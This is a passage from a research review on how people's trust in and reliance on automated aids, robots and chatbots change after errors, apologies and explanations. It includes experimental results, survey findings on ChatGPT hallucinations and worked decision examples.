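An error can also lead people to blame an aid. After each round of the game, Gall and Stanton's participants rated how responsible their teammate was for the team's errors, from 1 to 7. The table shows average blame in the harder missions, combining those with passengers and those with supplies. Participants held the rank of two stars.

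| Teammate's rank | Humanlike | Machinelike |
|---|---|---|
| One star (subordinate) | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Two stars (equal) | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Three stars (superior) | 4.1 | 3.6 |

People blamed a humanlike subordinate significantly less than a machinelike one. At the other two ranks, they blamed the humanlike teammate slightly more, though not significantly. When participants explained whom they blamed most, some wrote that they had "expected more" from three-star agents. This suggests that a badge of rank can also cause the disappointment that the perfect automation schema predicts when machines make errors.

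However, people probably didn't take much notice of the badges. When asked whether each teammate was a leader or a follower, they gave all six almost the same score, between 3.75 and 3.95 out of 7. With only 31 people and many possible comparisons, some of the differences by rank could be due to chance.

Gall and Stanton review research that suggests why humanlike features might increase blame. In a study of a military dilemma, 72 per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about an AI agent, but only 51 per cent were comfortable blaming an autonomous drone. The researchers thought that people pictured the drone as a passive metal device and the AI as something that could deserve blame. Giving a machine a face could make people see it more as they saw the AI. Blame is different from lost trust, however. A screener may blame a colleague for one careless mistake and still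 expect them to read the next scan correctly, or distrust a broken program without blaming it.

### First impressions without a failure

Much of the research on humanlike design does not examine what happens after a failure. Pak and colleagues describe a 2007 meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues, who combined 25 studies of computer interfaces with and without a humanlike figure, usually a face. A face had a consistent but small effect on people's subjective reactions, with a correlation of 0.16, equivalent to about a third of a standard deviation. For performance, the correlation was only 0.09, so the face accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

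*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* cites a meta-analysis of research on robots, which found that human features had a robust positive effect on trust. In de Visser's experiments, by contrast, people initially trusted the more humanlike agents less. The comparisons differ because de Visser's scale ended with a human, and people may expect a computer to beat a human at finding patterns even if they prefer a robot with a face to one without.

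*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* also reports an experiment in which 1,256 people used a financial adviser with different humanlike designs. People who saw the adviser as more humanlike had more trust in its competence and more emotional trust in it, and thought its advice less risky. Among people who knew little about finance, seeing the adviser as humanlike went with greater trust in its competence and so with less perceived risk, but among those who knew more, it went with greater perceived risk.

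If a humanlike manner reassures novices most, it reassures the people least able to recognise bad advice. The evidence for this is partly correlational, because the researchers assigned people to different designs but used each person's own impression of humanness to predict trust. People who already trust an adviser may come to see it as more human. The paper also describes a banking study in which perceived risk did not steadily rise or fall as an agent's appearance became more human. The pattern resembled the "uncanny valley", in which figures that look almost human seem eerie.

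These results are not direct evidence about resilience. A good first impression leaves users with more trust to lose, but it may also make them more willing to overlook a mistake. Gall and Stanton describe two more relevant experiments, which varied a robot's competence or warmth as well as its appearance. Participants watched a video of a person playing a shell game with a robot. They trusted the robot more when it was competent or warm, but a more humanlike appearance did not change how much either quality affected trust. If human features excused poor performance, competence should have mattered less for the more humanlike robot. The researchers thought their robots may not have differed enough in appearance for the effect to show.

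### An expressive robot with bad manners

A 2026 experiment by Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, including de Visser, used much stronger human features and a robot in the same room as the participants. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, 50 men talked and made decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. For half the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured agreement while listening. For the others, it spoke the same words but stayed motionless. A hidden operator controlled the robot from a script.

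In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each session had two interactions without errors, then one with errors. In every interaction, participants chatted with the robot for four minutes and then did two tasks. They picked the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for an item they had not chosen. They also ranked five paintings, listened to the robot's criticism and could then change their ranking. In the last interaction, the robot made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted people and asked them to repeat themselves.

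After the errors began, the robot's influence on people's choices fell by more than half, and their reported trust fell too. Being expressive did not protect the robot, which counts against trust resilience. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues acknowledge this in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026). They write that designers have commonly assumed lifelike robots earn trust that protects them when they make mistakes, and that research is beginning to show this assumption is faulty.

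It is less certain that being expressive made matters worse. Topoglu and colleagues conclude that expressive design can make a robot's errors disproportionately damaging to trust, and George Mason University describes a faster and larger decline for the expressive robot. Drexel University, however, says that reported trust dropped sharply for both versions, but that the loss carried over into people's choices only with the expressive robot. Ayaz and colleagues likewise write that errors reduced trust and influence with either robot, and that the robot's expressiveness changed how people's brains responded. With about 25 men in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the two drops only if that difference was large, about 0.8 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an expressive manner does not strongly protect trust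 than that it damages trust.

The brain measurements support the idea that people treated the expressive robot's errors as social events. When it misbehaved, activity rose in two areas at the front of the brain, one involved in noticing broken expectations and the other in working out what someone else intends. Activity in the two areas also became more closely coordinated. Topoglu and colleagues did not see this pattern with the motionless robot. But researchers cannot tell what someone is thinking from activity in these areas, and making sense of an awkward conversation could produce the same pattern without any feeling of betrayal.

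The Pepper experiment also measured oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding between people. Participants with more oxytocin in their saliva during the expressive robot's errors trusted the robot less and followed it less often. De Visser's group had studied the hormone in 2017, and *Our Robots, Our Team* cites earlier work in which it increased trust in automated agents and compliance with their advice. The two results are compatible if the body releases more oxytocin when a social situation needs attention. Saliva measurements show only a correlation, whereas giving people the hormone tests its effect. That effect may also depend on the person. The University of Zurich reported in August 2026 that oxytocin increases trust among men who are not very trusting by disposition.

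The type of error may explain why this experiment and the one from 2016 had conflicting results. De Visser's earlier agents gave worse and worse advice about patterns, whereas Pepper interrupted people and talked nonsense. A robot that nods and makes eye contact seems to know how to hold a conversation, so people are more jarred when it interrupts, but wrong advice about a pattern doesn't violate that expectation. The paintings also had no correct ranking, so participants who stopped listening to Pepper were not necessarily making better or worse decisions.

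*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) partly tests the idea that a social breach is worse from a humanlike partner. In its simulated military mission, some partners explained that they had missed a hazard, and others that they had knowingly taken the riskier route to save time. Knowingly leading someone into danger is worse than interrupting them, yet people judged the human and robot partners alike. However, both partners spoke and gave reasons, so even the robot may have seemed social enough for people to judge it as they would a person. A clearer test would have an expressive robot and a motionless one each give some participants a wrong answer politely and others a correct answer rudely.

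## Experiments on how an error is explained

The perceived cause of a machine's error may affect trust more than the machine's face or manners, which tell users little about why it went wrong. Attribution theory holds that people are harder on machines because they expect a machine's errors to recur. If so, the difference in how people judge human and machine advisers should shrink once they believe that the machine can correct itself. Some researchers have tested this by keeping the error the same and changing what people believe about the system or the task. Others have studied explanations and apologies that follow an error.

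### Identical forecasts from two kinds of system

In the first of three studies by Candrian and Scherer, 286 people forecast the first-year grades of 12 college students, one per round. In each round they also saw a system's forecast, then learned the true grade and rated their confidence in the system from 0 to 100. The system was almost exactly right in every round except the sixth, when it missed by more than 20 per cent. The forecasts were identical for all participants, but half believed they came from an "AI" system and half believed they came from an "algorithmic" one.

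After the error, trust averaged 67.14 for the AI and 57.11 for the algorithmic system. Trust in the AI also recovered faster, by about 2.4 points per round compared with 1.6 for the algorithmic system. At the end, participants rated a similar error as more likely to happen again with the algorithmic system, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of how much control each system had over the cause did not differ significantly. The cause therefore seemed more lasting for the algorithmic system, as attribution theory predicts.

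The evidence that this belief affected trust is less direct. Candrian and Scherer tested whether it explained people's satisfaction with the system, but not whether it explained their trust. The published coefficients imply that the belief accounted for a difference in satisfaction of only about 0.12 points out of 7. Participants judged the cause after all 12 rounds, so losing trust may have led some of them to expect another error.

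The result may be due to the description participants read of their system rather than the word "AI", as Candrian and Scherer acknowledge. The description said that the system either learned or followed rules, and it was included because many participants might not have known what "algorithmic" meant. Participants' ratings reflected this difference. On a seven-point scale from mechanical to adaptive, they rated the AI 6.49 and the algorithmic system 3.03. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of believing that a system learns than about the effect of labels, which makes it more relevant to attribution theory but less useful to a company choosing a product name.

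Rieger and colleagues found no such difference between an AI and a conventional system, but their experiments could easily have missed a gap of five or even ten points.

### Failures on easy and difficult tasks

The second study, with 657 people, used prices instead of grades. Participants saw ten weeks of closing prices for a stock or a cryptocurrency, forecast the next one, and could revise their forecast after seeing the system's. The system was usually within about 1 per cent of the true price, but missed by almost 20 per cent in round six. Trust after the error averaged 67.07 for the AI and 62.65 for the algorithmic system, a gap less than half as large as in the first study. The difference remained when Candrian and Scherer controlled for each person's trust in the system just before the error. They did not report that check for the first study, where some of the gap may have existed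 from the start.

The researchers included cryptocurrencies because their prices are harder to predict, and they expected people who blame the task for a failure to care less whether the system can learn. The table shows trust after the error and the number of points regained per round.

| Task | AI: trust after error | Algorithmic: trust after error | AI: points regained | Algorithmic: points regained |
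|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades (first study) | 67.14 | 57.11 | 2.36 | 1.63 |
| Stocks | 66.49 | 59.44 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 67.66 | 65.47 | 1.05 | 0.73 |

Candrian and Scherer conclude that the harder task eliminated the difference between the systems, because the gap in trust after the error was statistically significant for stocks but not for cryptocurrencies. But those two results don't establish that the gaps differ from each other. The direct test of whether the gap depended on the task was not significant (p = 0.122, or 0.333 after accounting for earlier trust). Based on the published figures, the gap was 4.9 points larger for stocks, with a margin of error of about ±6. A harder task might therefore remove most of the difference or none of it.

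The recovery rates support the claim even less. The algorithmic system regained trust at almost the same rate in both tasks, and the gap between the systems was narrower for cryptocurrencies mainly because the AI regained trust a little more slowly there. The difference between the systems depended significantly on the task only for satisfaction (p = 0.044). The stock and cryptocurrency rounds also used different price data, so the tasks differed in more than difficulty.

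There is stronger evidence that failures on easy tasks damage trust more than failures on difficult ones. Candrian and Scherer based their prediction partly on two experiments that Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published in 2006, in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall. The second experiment had similar results whether the aid missed targets or reported ones that weren't there.

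These experiments measured reliance as well as trust. In the first experiment, one aid failed only on easy targets, which people could manage without it. People then rejected its advice on the difficult trials, where they needed help and the aid had missed nothing. They seem to have taken an easy mistake as evidence of a general fault. Madhavan and colleagues recommend telling users specifically where an aid's limits are, which would allow a screener to distrust a program on one kind of scan and still use it on the rest.

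In practice, aids also make more errors on difficult tasks, which complicates any general rule. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who find a task hard may rely on an aid even when they would do better alone, but they may also notice its more frequent errors and rely on it less. Candrian and Scherer held the size of the error roughly constant, so they tested only whether a hard task excuses the error.

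### Explaining what went wrong

In the third study, 561 people did the stock task, and half of them received a short explanation after the system's error. The explanation made no difference to trust immediately afterwards. People again trusted the AI more (64.68 against 60.17), whether or not they had seen an explanation.

The explanation sped up the recovery of trust over the following rounds, but only for the algorithmic system. Trust in that system rose by 0.90 points per round without the explanation and by 1.73 with it. For the AI, the rates were 1.24 and 1.30. By the last round, the faster recovery would have added about four points, close to the gap between the two systems just after the error. Candrian and Scherer interpret this as evidence that an explanation helps when people would otherwise assume a lasting cause. However, the evidence that it increased the recovery rate more for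 one system than the other is weak (p = 0.044), and they report no ratings of how lasting the cause seemed in this study.

People regained trust in the unexplained algorithm surprisingly slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with a lasting fault is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and one with a temporary fault is wrong 2 per cent of the time. After one error, a user puts the chance that the fault is lasting at 80 per cent for the algorithm and 40 per cent for the AI. Expected reliability is then 76 per cent for the algorithm and 87 per cent for the AI. Six correct forecasts would raise these figures to 88 and 96 per cent. Trust in the algorithm should recover faster, because the user expected more errors from it.

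Candrian and Scherer's participants did the opposite in the first study and in the stock task of the second, so they must have given the algorithm less credit for its later successes. They may have thought that it fails on a particular kind of case that had not come up again. If so, six good forecasts for other stocks would prove very little. An explanation could help people know which cases to worry about. This would also account for the delay, since people would need to see more forecasts before they could use the information. An explanation can also make people regain trust faster in an aid that doesn't deserve it. In this study the system was accurate again, so the extra trust did no harm.

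### Watching a machine improve

None of these three studies included a human adviser. They show that people's beliefs about the cause of an error can change how they treat a machine, but not whether those beliefs explain why people treat machines and human advisers differently.

In *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020), 452 participants made forecasts for a possible bonus and decided how far to rely on an adviser whose advice was not fully accurate. The researchers varied whether the adviser was human or an algorithm, whether participants had already observed the adviser's performance, and whether that performance improved over time.

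People who had not seen the adviser perform relied equally on the human and the algorithm. Those who had seen the adviser err treated the two differently, and relied less on the algorithm than people who had no experience of it. This loss of reliance disappeared if the algorithm demonstrated that it could learn. The harsher treatment of algorithms therefore seems to depend at least partly on the belief that they will not improve, as attribution theory predicts. The result compares reliance on the algorithm before and after people became familiar with it, so it doesn't show that people would treat a learning algorithm exactly like a learning colleague.

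Showing people that an adviser has learned also shows them that it has become more accurate. If its latest forecasts are its best, people have a good reason to follow the next one, even with no opinion about why the earlier ones were wrong. To separate the effect of learning from that of recent accuracy, researchers would need to use advisers with equally good recent records and tell participants that only one had learned from its errors.

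*Preventing algorithm aversion* tested a "learning" label, which told people that an algorithm's predictions became more precise over time but gave no evidence of it. Across five studies, the researchers paid 1,167 people according to their choices or performance on financial or healthcare tasks. People used algorithms more when they carried the label. This result measures reliance, and it isolates the effect of the claim better than Candrian and Scherer's longer descriptions do. It is weaker evidence about forgiveness, because people may favour a learning algorithm before it has made any mistake. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022), which reports seven preregistered studies, likewise proposes learning from mistakes as the remedy for consumers' reluctance to take algorithmic advice.

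In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) asked 905 people to evaluate human and AI performance that was either consistently good or improving. The preference for humans was significantly smaller when both had improved. This held for tattoo design as well as for law, logistics and sales. It fits the idea that people already assume humans learn, so evidence of learning improves their opinion of the AI more. But the preference could also have shrunk because people thought less of a tattoo artist who had only recently become good. The experiments measured preference and did not test whether people would follow an adviser's next piece of advice after it had just been wrong.

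People may also judge an algorithm's error more harshly because using an algorithm was the unusual choice. A doctor who follows a new program may seem to have taken a risk, while following a colleague is normal even if the advice proves wrong. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) examined this role of convention in two studies with 1,199 people, reported in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. If convention matters, some of the apparent bias against machines should fade as they become the usual source of advice, even if beliefs about whether machines learn stay the same.

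*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) examined how consumers react to a brand after an algorithm's error has caused harm. Consumers were less forgiving when the algorithm used machine learning, which contradicts the claim that learning makes people more forgiving. They were also less forgiving when the algorithm had human features.

The findings may conflict because the studies asked people different questions. Candrian and Scherer's participants rated their confidence in the next forecast, which should be better if the system can correct itself. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's consumers judged the company behind a harmful failure. People may think a system that learns was more capable of knowing better, and may blame the company more for releasing it, even if the error is unlikely to recur. A screener could think a hospital was wrong to install a program and still expect its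 next verdict to be correct. The finding about brands is therefore a reason to doubt that learning reduces blame, but it is weaker evidence on whether learning protects trust in an aid.

### Apologies from chatbots

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research from 2020 to 2023 and listed twelve parts that an apology may have, including the word "sorry", an acceptance of responsibility, an explanation, an expression of regret, a promise to reform and an offer to put things right. For a user deciding whether to follow the next recommendation, a credible promise to reform is much more useful than regret, which carries no information about whether the error will recur. Earlier work described in the review found that apologies could restore an agent's likeability without fully restoring how intelligent it seemed.

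Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared three apologies from a chatbot. One said only "I'm sorry", one also gave the cause of the error, and one focused on the inconvenience or harm to the user. The 162 participants read conversations in which a fictional user caught the chatbot making a mistake. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, cited an article that didn't exist, or suggested nursing and teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies, each followed by the same successful correction.

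Participants preferred apologies that explained the error overall, and clearly so for the booking error. After the biased career advice, they preferred the apology that acknowledged the harm. Some thought the explanation, which mentioned bias in the training data, was an excuse. For the invented article, no apology was significantly more popular than another.

The content of the explanations may account for part of this pattern. The chatbot said it gave the wrong time because it had overlooked a time zone, which sounds like an isolated slip. It said it invented the article because it produces text from patterns in its training data, without checking facts as it goes. This more general admission gives the user a good reason to expect more invented articles. About 7 per cent of the reasons people gave for rejecting explanatory apologies were that the explanation made the chatbot less credible.

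People were also more likely to say they would trust the chatbot's next answer after the booking error than after either of the other errors. One participant was not angry about the invented article but would probably stop using the chatbot because "I would expect it to make a mistake again". Attribution theory describes this reasoning, which is also quite sensible.

However, the experiment mainly measured which apologies participants preferred. Participants never rated their trust before and after an apology, and their ratings of future trust concerned the type of error, not the type of apology. A user may like a considerate apology and still check every citation by hand. Every conversation also ended with a correct answer and a satisfied Alice, whereas real chatbots sometimes make another mistake after apologizing.

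The explanation that best restores trust after an error may depend on how human the machine seems. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Song in which humanlike agents restored trust better when they blamed themselves, and machinelike agents did better when they blamed something external. If that result is general, the effect of the perceived cause depends on the machine's appearance, so the two cannot be ranked as separate influences. It also gives designers an incentive to misstate the cause, since the explanation that restores the most trust may not be the true one.

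### A robot that looks sorry

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tracked trust before and after a robot's apology. Thirty university students worked with a four-legged robot that had a screen for a face. The robot fetched bricks for a wall they were building and, in a separate task, counted the bricks left in storage. In each task, it first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, and then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

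| Average trust (0–100) | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

People regained 44 per cent of the lost trust after the apology in the fetching task and 38 per cent in the counting task. Since everyone saw the apology, the experiment cannot show how much of this recovery the apology caused. Some of the recovery could have happened because participants' initial annoyance wore off, or because they guessed that the researchers expected the apology to help.

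On the separate questions, ratings of the robot's competence and consistency fell from the 70s to the low 50s after the first failure, and the apology raised them only to the low 60s. Ratings of its warmth and communication had fallen less and returned to the high 70s. This matches the earlier finding that apologies restore likeability better than perceived intelligence. It also suggests that a single trust score can overstate how far an apology has repaired trust in the robot's work, which is what matters when someone needs a correct count.

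An apology may annoy people who care mainly about performance. The five participants with the most negative views of robots trusted the robot less after its first apology. Five people are far too few for a firm conclusion, but several of these sceptics explained that on a noisy building site under time pressure, they would rather the robot fixed the problem than apologised.

Naderi and colleagues also asked participants whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. The answer is a closer measure of reliance than a trust rating, though it is still a stated intention. After one failure, 90 per cent said yes, and after two, 63 per cent did, although the robot gave the same apology both times. Those who refused after the second failure commonly said that two errors in two simple tasks meant the robot was not yet reliable enough. They had accepted the first failure as a slip,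 but the second made a lasting fault more plausible.

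## Questionnaires and reports from users

Participants disagreed about whether to give the brick-fetching robot another chance after its second failure, so people evidently differ in how much they infer from a machine's mistakes. Researchers use questionnaires to find out whether beliefs about machines partly explain this difference.

### A questionnaire for the perfect automation schema

Dzindolet and colleagues had inferred the perfect automation schema from what students expected and chose. Huber, Lee and colleagues set out to measure it directly with a questionnaire in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015). Later researchers usually credit the questionnaire to their co-author Stephanie Merritt.

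*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* quotes an item from each of the questionnaire's two parts. "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions" measures high expectations, and "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken" measures all-or-none belief. Someone can agree with either statement and reject the other. For example, one screener may expect programs to be right nearly always but not consider a program broken after one error, while another may expect little of programs in general and consider each one broken after its first error.

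In two studies, Huber and colleagues had participants fill in the questionnaire, work with automated aids that made errors, and rate their trust. The questionnaire's two parts were weakly related, with correlations of 0.05 in one sample and 0.38 in the other. Only the part on all-or-none belief significantly predicted how far trust fell after the errors, so Huber's group suggests that this part alone may best represent the schema.

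This fits the earlier calculation and removes much of the original explanation, that people punish machines because they expected so much of them. But people who think in absolutes about machines may also think that way about colleagues, and the questionnaire asks only about automated systems. To find out whether the belief is specific to machines, researchers could add matching statements about human advisers and include a human adviser who also makes errors.

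In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) describe the 2015 results as showing that all-or-none believers trusted the aid more at first and then lost trust more steeply. If so, their trust may have fallen more steeply partly because it started higher.

### Pilots and a system that rarely intervenes

Lyons and Guznov used the same two measures, high expectations and all-or-none belief, in three studies, and their results appear to reverse the earlier finding. In the first two studies, participants worked with a human–robot interaction simulator. In the third, F-16 pilots gave their views of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In all three, higher expectations were associated with greater trust, but all-or-none belief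 was not.

Brady and colleagues pooled the available correlations and also found that self-reported trust was moderately related to high expectations and almost unrelated to all-or-none belief. However, these estimates are not an independent check, because they came from studies by the same authors.

The two sets of findings need not conflict, because Lyons and Guznov examined how much people trusted a machine, while Huber's group examined how far trust fell. An example with four invented users shows how both results could be true.

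| Expectations | All-or-none belief | Trust before error | Trust after error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| High | Strong | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Low | Weak | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low | Strong | 60 | 20 | 40 |

Before the error, trust depends only on expectations. The drop in trust after the error depends only on all-or-none belief, so the level of trust after the error depends on both. The findings would therefore be harder to reconcile if Lyons and Guznov's participants had seen their machine fail badly before rating it.

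That is unlikely to be a problem for the pilots. Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust*, an article about Lyons's group, quotes a remark that the collision system "does not interfere very often". Pilots who seldom see it act will seldom see it make a mistake, so even one with a firm all-or-none belief about machines could keep thinking that this one works. The system also differs from the aids in most of the experiments because it flies the aircraft itself rather than giving advice. Pilots who trust it are willing to let it overrule them, which screeners don't have to accept from a program.

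The link Lyons and Guznov found between high expectations and trust in a particular machine may also partly reflect a general tendency to trust machines. In a sample of 475 online workers, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that this general tendency correlated with high expectations (0.35) but hardly at all with all-or-none belief (−0.04).

People with higher expectations also said they would monitor automation less often in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car. People who aren't watching will miss some errors, so high expectations could keep trust up in daily use without making anyone more forgiving. This doesn't apply when an experimenter stages an obvious error, because participants will notice it.

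### How common the beliefs are

On average, the same 475 people did not hold either belief. They scored 2.65 for high expectations and 2.70 for all-or-none belief on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of people were above neutral on the all-or-none items, and only about 4 per cent averaged 4 ("agree") or more.

Rieger and colleagues found that people forgave human and artificial advisers about equally on average, which is compatible with a minority being much harder on machines. Suppose that 4 per cent of participants lost 30 points more trust in a machine than in a human after the same error, and that everyone else treated the two alike. The average drops would differ by only 1.2 points. If a third of participants each lost an extra 10 points of trust in the machine, the difference would be about 3 points. Both differences are well within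 the margin of error of roughly ±6 points for the three experiments combined.

The questionnaire is fairly imprecise at identifying that minority. Internal consistency, which measures how well a scale's items agree and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69 for high expectations and 0.64 for all-or-none belief in the larger sample. The two parts correlated at 0.60, much higher than in the 2015 samples, so it is less clear that they measure separate beliefs. By a standard formula, an internal consistency of 0.64 would make a true correlation of 0.30 with another measure appear as 0.24. Brady and colleagues therefore warn that all-or-none belief may seem unrelated to trust partly because its items are poor.

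Gibson, Capiola and colleagues wrote new items to address this, and their scale was acceptably consistent in two studies. But it was only about as good as the old scale at predicting how trustworthy people thought a system was, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use. The new items might still improve predictions of how far trust falls after an error.

Intending to rely on a system is also different from relying on it. Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, studied a medical screening task in which people could use an automated aid. Their personal characteristics predicted how much they said they trusted automation, but did not significantly predict how much they used it. The characteristics measured included personality and desire for control, but not the perfect automation schema. If all-or-none belief works the same way, it could predict which screeners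 will complain about a program after an error, but not which will stop using it.

### What chatbot users say about false answers

Language models sometimes produce false statements worded as confidently as true ones, an error usually called a hallucination. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. The survey ran between December 2024 and January 2025, so the answers concern models that are now old. The results cover 187 people, because five had never used ChatGPT.

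Of these users, 49 per cent reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 per cent a minor loss of trust and 31 per cent a significant one. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation rather than to distrust everything. That may be right, but the percentages support it less than they seem to, because only 68 per cent of users said they had personally encountered a hallucination, while 18 per cent said they had not and 14 per cent were unsure.

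If everyone in those last two groups reported unchanged trust, only 17 of every 68 people who had knowingly encountered a hallucination did so, or 25 per cent. If no one in those groups did, the figure would be 72 per cent. The second case is conceivable because the survey showed participants an example of a hallucination, and some lost trust only when they saw it. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. The published figures therefore don't show whether most people who notice ChatGPT making a false statement trust it as much as before.

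Users gave more detail about how they check answers. Of these users, 51 per cent said they checked selectively, 38 per cent always and 11 per cent never. A quarter said they decided whether to check by considering what would happen if the answer were wrong. They checked material for a university essay, for example, but not a piece of trivia. Only 11 per cent said they consciously varied their trust.

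One of these users trusted ChatGPT "100%" when it was acceptable to be wrong, but only 70 to 80 per cent when the answer had to be correct. Taken literally, this is odd, because lower stakes don't make an answer more likely to be true. The user may ask harder questions when more is at stake. More probably, they need to be surer of an answer before they act on it. If so, they are describing reliance rather than trust.

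The kind of false answer matters too, judging by comments that Ashktorab and colleagues collected on their fictional chatbot conversations. Readers expressed distrust in about 18 per cent of comments after the chatbot cited an article that didn't exist, compared with 9 per cent after it gave the wrong time for a booking. In another 20 per cent of comments on the invented article, readers said their trust would depend on how the AI performed in future, compared with 12 per cent for the booking. But in 20 per cent of comments on the invented article, readers accepted that AI can make mistakes. They lost nothing from an error in someone else's conversation, which may have made it easier to accept.

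### What users do with false answers

People's accounts of their own checking may be unreliable. Some participants who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verified ChatGPT's output also admitted accepting its summaries uncritically. Ryser's group cites a survey in which only 27 per cent of users in Germany verified AI-generated content, and another in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Either their own participants were unusually careful, or some of them overstated how careful they were.

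The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email. People who volunteer for a survey about ChatGPT may know more about its faults than most users do. People who gave up on ChatGPT after one bad answer were also less likely to take part, which would make the loss of trust look smaller than it is.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews evidence on what people do when an AI adviser gives them false information. It focuses mainly on advisers that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer-service chatbot, though most of the studies it found come from related settings. It distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or checking directly.

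People in these studies seem less discerning in their behaviour than in their survey answers. In one study, researchers planted plausible false information in a language model's responses and logged what 77 people did during quizzes, article summaries and trip planning. Those who relied on the model too much often pasted in whole paragraphs, and they accepted false information even after hesitating over it. In another study, people who used a language model to search for cars were more satisfied with the experience even when their decisions were less accurate.

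Lower trust in AI does not necessarily protect people from believing its false claims. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source reduced participants' general trust in it, but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. A user could therefore truthfully report trusting an AI less and still believe its next false answer. In a separate trial, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice.

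More specific information seems to help people notice an AI system's errors. In three kinds of task, people detected more errors when researchers described where the system tended to fail. Citing sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because it made the answers easier to check, but explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Many of Ryser's participants said they checked more when the stakes were higher, but there is little behavioural evidence on whether people do. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared riskier and safer topics within the same design. Court records suggest that high stakes are not always enough to make people check. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations, although nobody knows how many other filings contained false material that a lawyer caught in time.

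Most of this research examines whether people accept a false answer, not how they treat the adviser after catching one. Researchers could use chat logs to check whether a user who catches an invented citation opens more sources or pastes less text over the following week, and a survey to ask the same user how much trust they had lost.

Such a study would still need a human adviser for comparison. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues remarked that ChatGPT can make mistakes like a human, but the researchers did not ask how people had reacted to a colleague's false statements. Without those answers, we cannot tell whether the 31 per cent of users who reported a significant loss of trust judged ChatGPT more harshly or more leniently than they would a person. A colleague who cited a nonexistent article might lose far more trust than a chatbot, because people would suspect dishonesty.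 Researchers could ask the same people about the last time a colleague confidently told them something untrue, but people probably remember a colleague's worst mistakes better than ordinary ones.

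## How much trust an error should cost

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 31 per cent of ChatGPT users reported that false answers had significantly lowered their trust. Whether they overreacted depends on how good ChatGPT was at the tasks they gave it and how well they would have done alone. The same is true of any aid, so neither keeping trust after an error nor losing it sharply is good in itself.

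Suppose a user is right 70 per cent of the time alone and has an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the user stops using the aid after one error, they get 70 of every 100 decisions right, 20 fewer than if they had kept following it. But the error may be a sign that the aid has got worse, perhaps because the hospital bought a new scanner that the aid handles badly. If the aid is now right only 50 per cent of the time, a user who keeps following it gets 50 of every 100 decisions right, 20 fewer than they would alone. Trust resilience would help this user in the first case and harm them in the second.

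One error makes it more likely that the user has the failing aid, but doesn't prove it. An error is five times as likely from the failing aid as from the good one (0.5 against 0.1). Leaving a good aid is as bad as staying with a failing one, so the user should leave once the chance that the aid is failing is above 50 per cent. If that chance starts at 5 per cent, one error raises it to 21 per cent, and the user should stay. A second error in a row raises it to 57 per cent, and the user should leave. If the chance starts at 20 per cent, one error raises it to 56 per cent, and the user should leave after that error.

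The user's own skill matters too. Someone who is right 85 per cent of the time alone loses 5 correct answers by dropping the good aid, but 35 by staying with the failing one. They should drop the aid once the chance that it is failing is above 12.5 per cent, so one error is enough reason to do so even if they had thought failure unlikely. Two people can therefore see the same mistake and agree on how likely the aid is to be failing, yet only one of them should keep using it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of 70 to 75 per cent reliability, below which an aid may leave people worse off than no aid. That threshold suits the user in the example, but an expert needs a more reliable aid, and a beginner could benefit from a less reliable one.

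### Two measures of calibration

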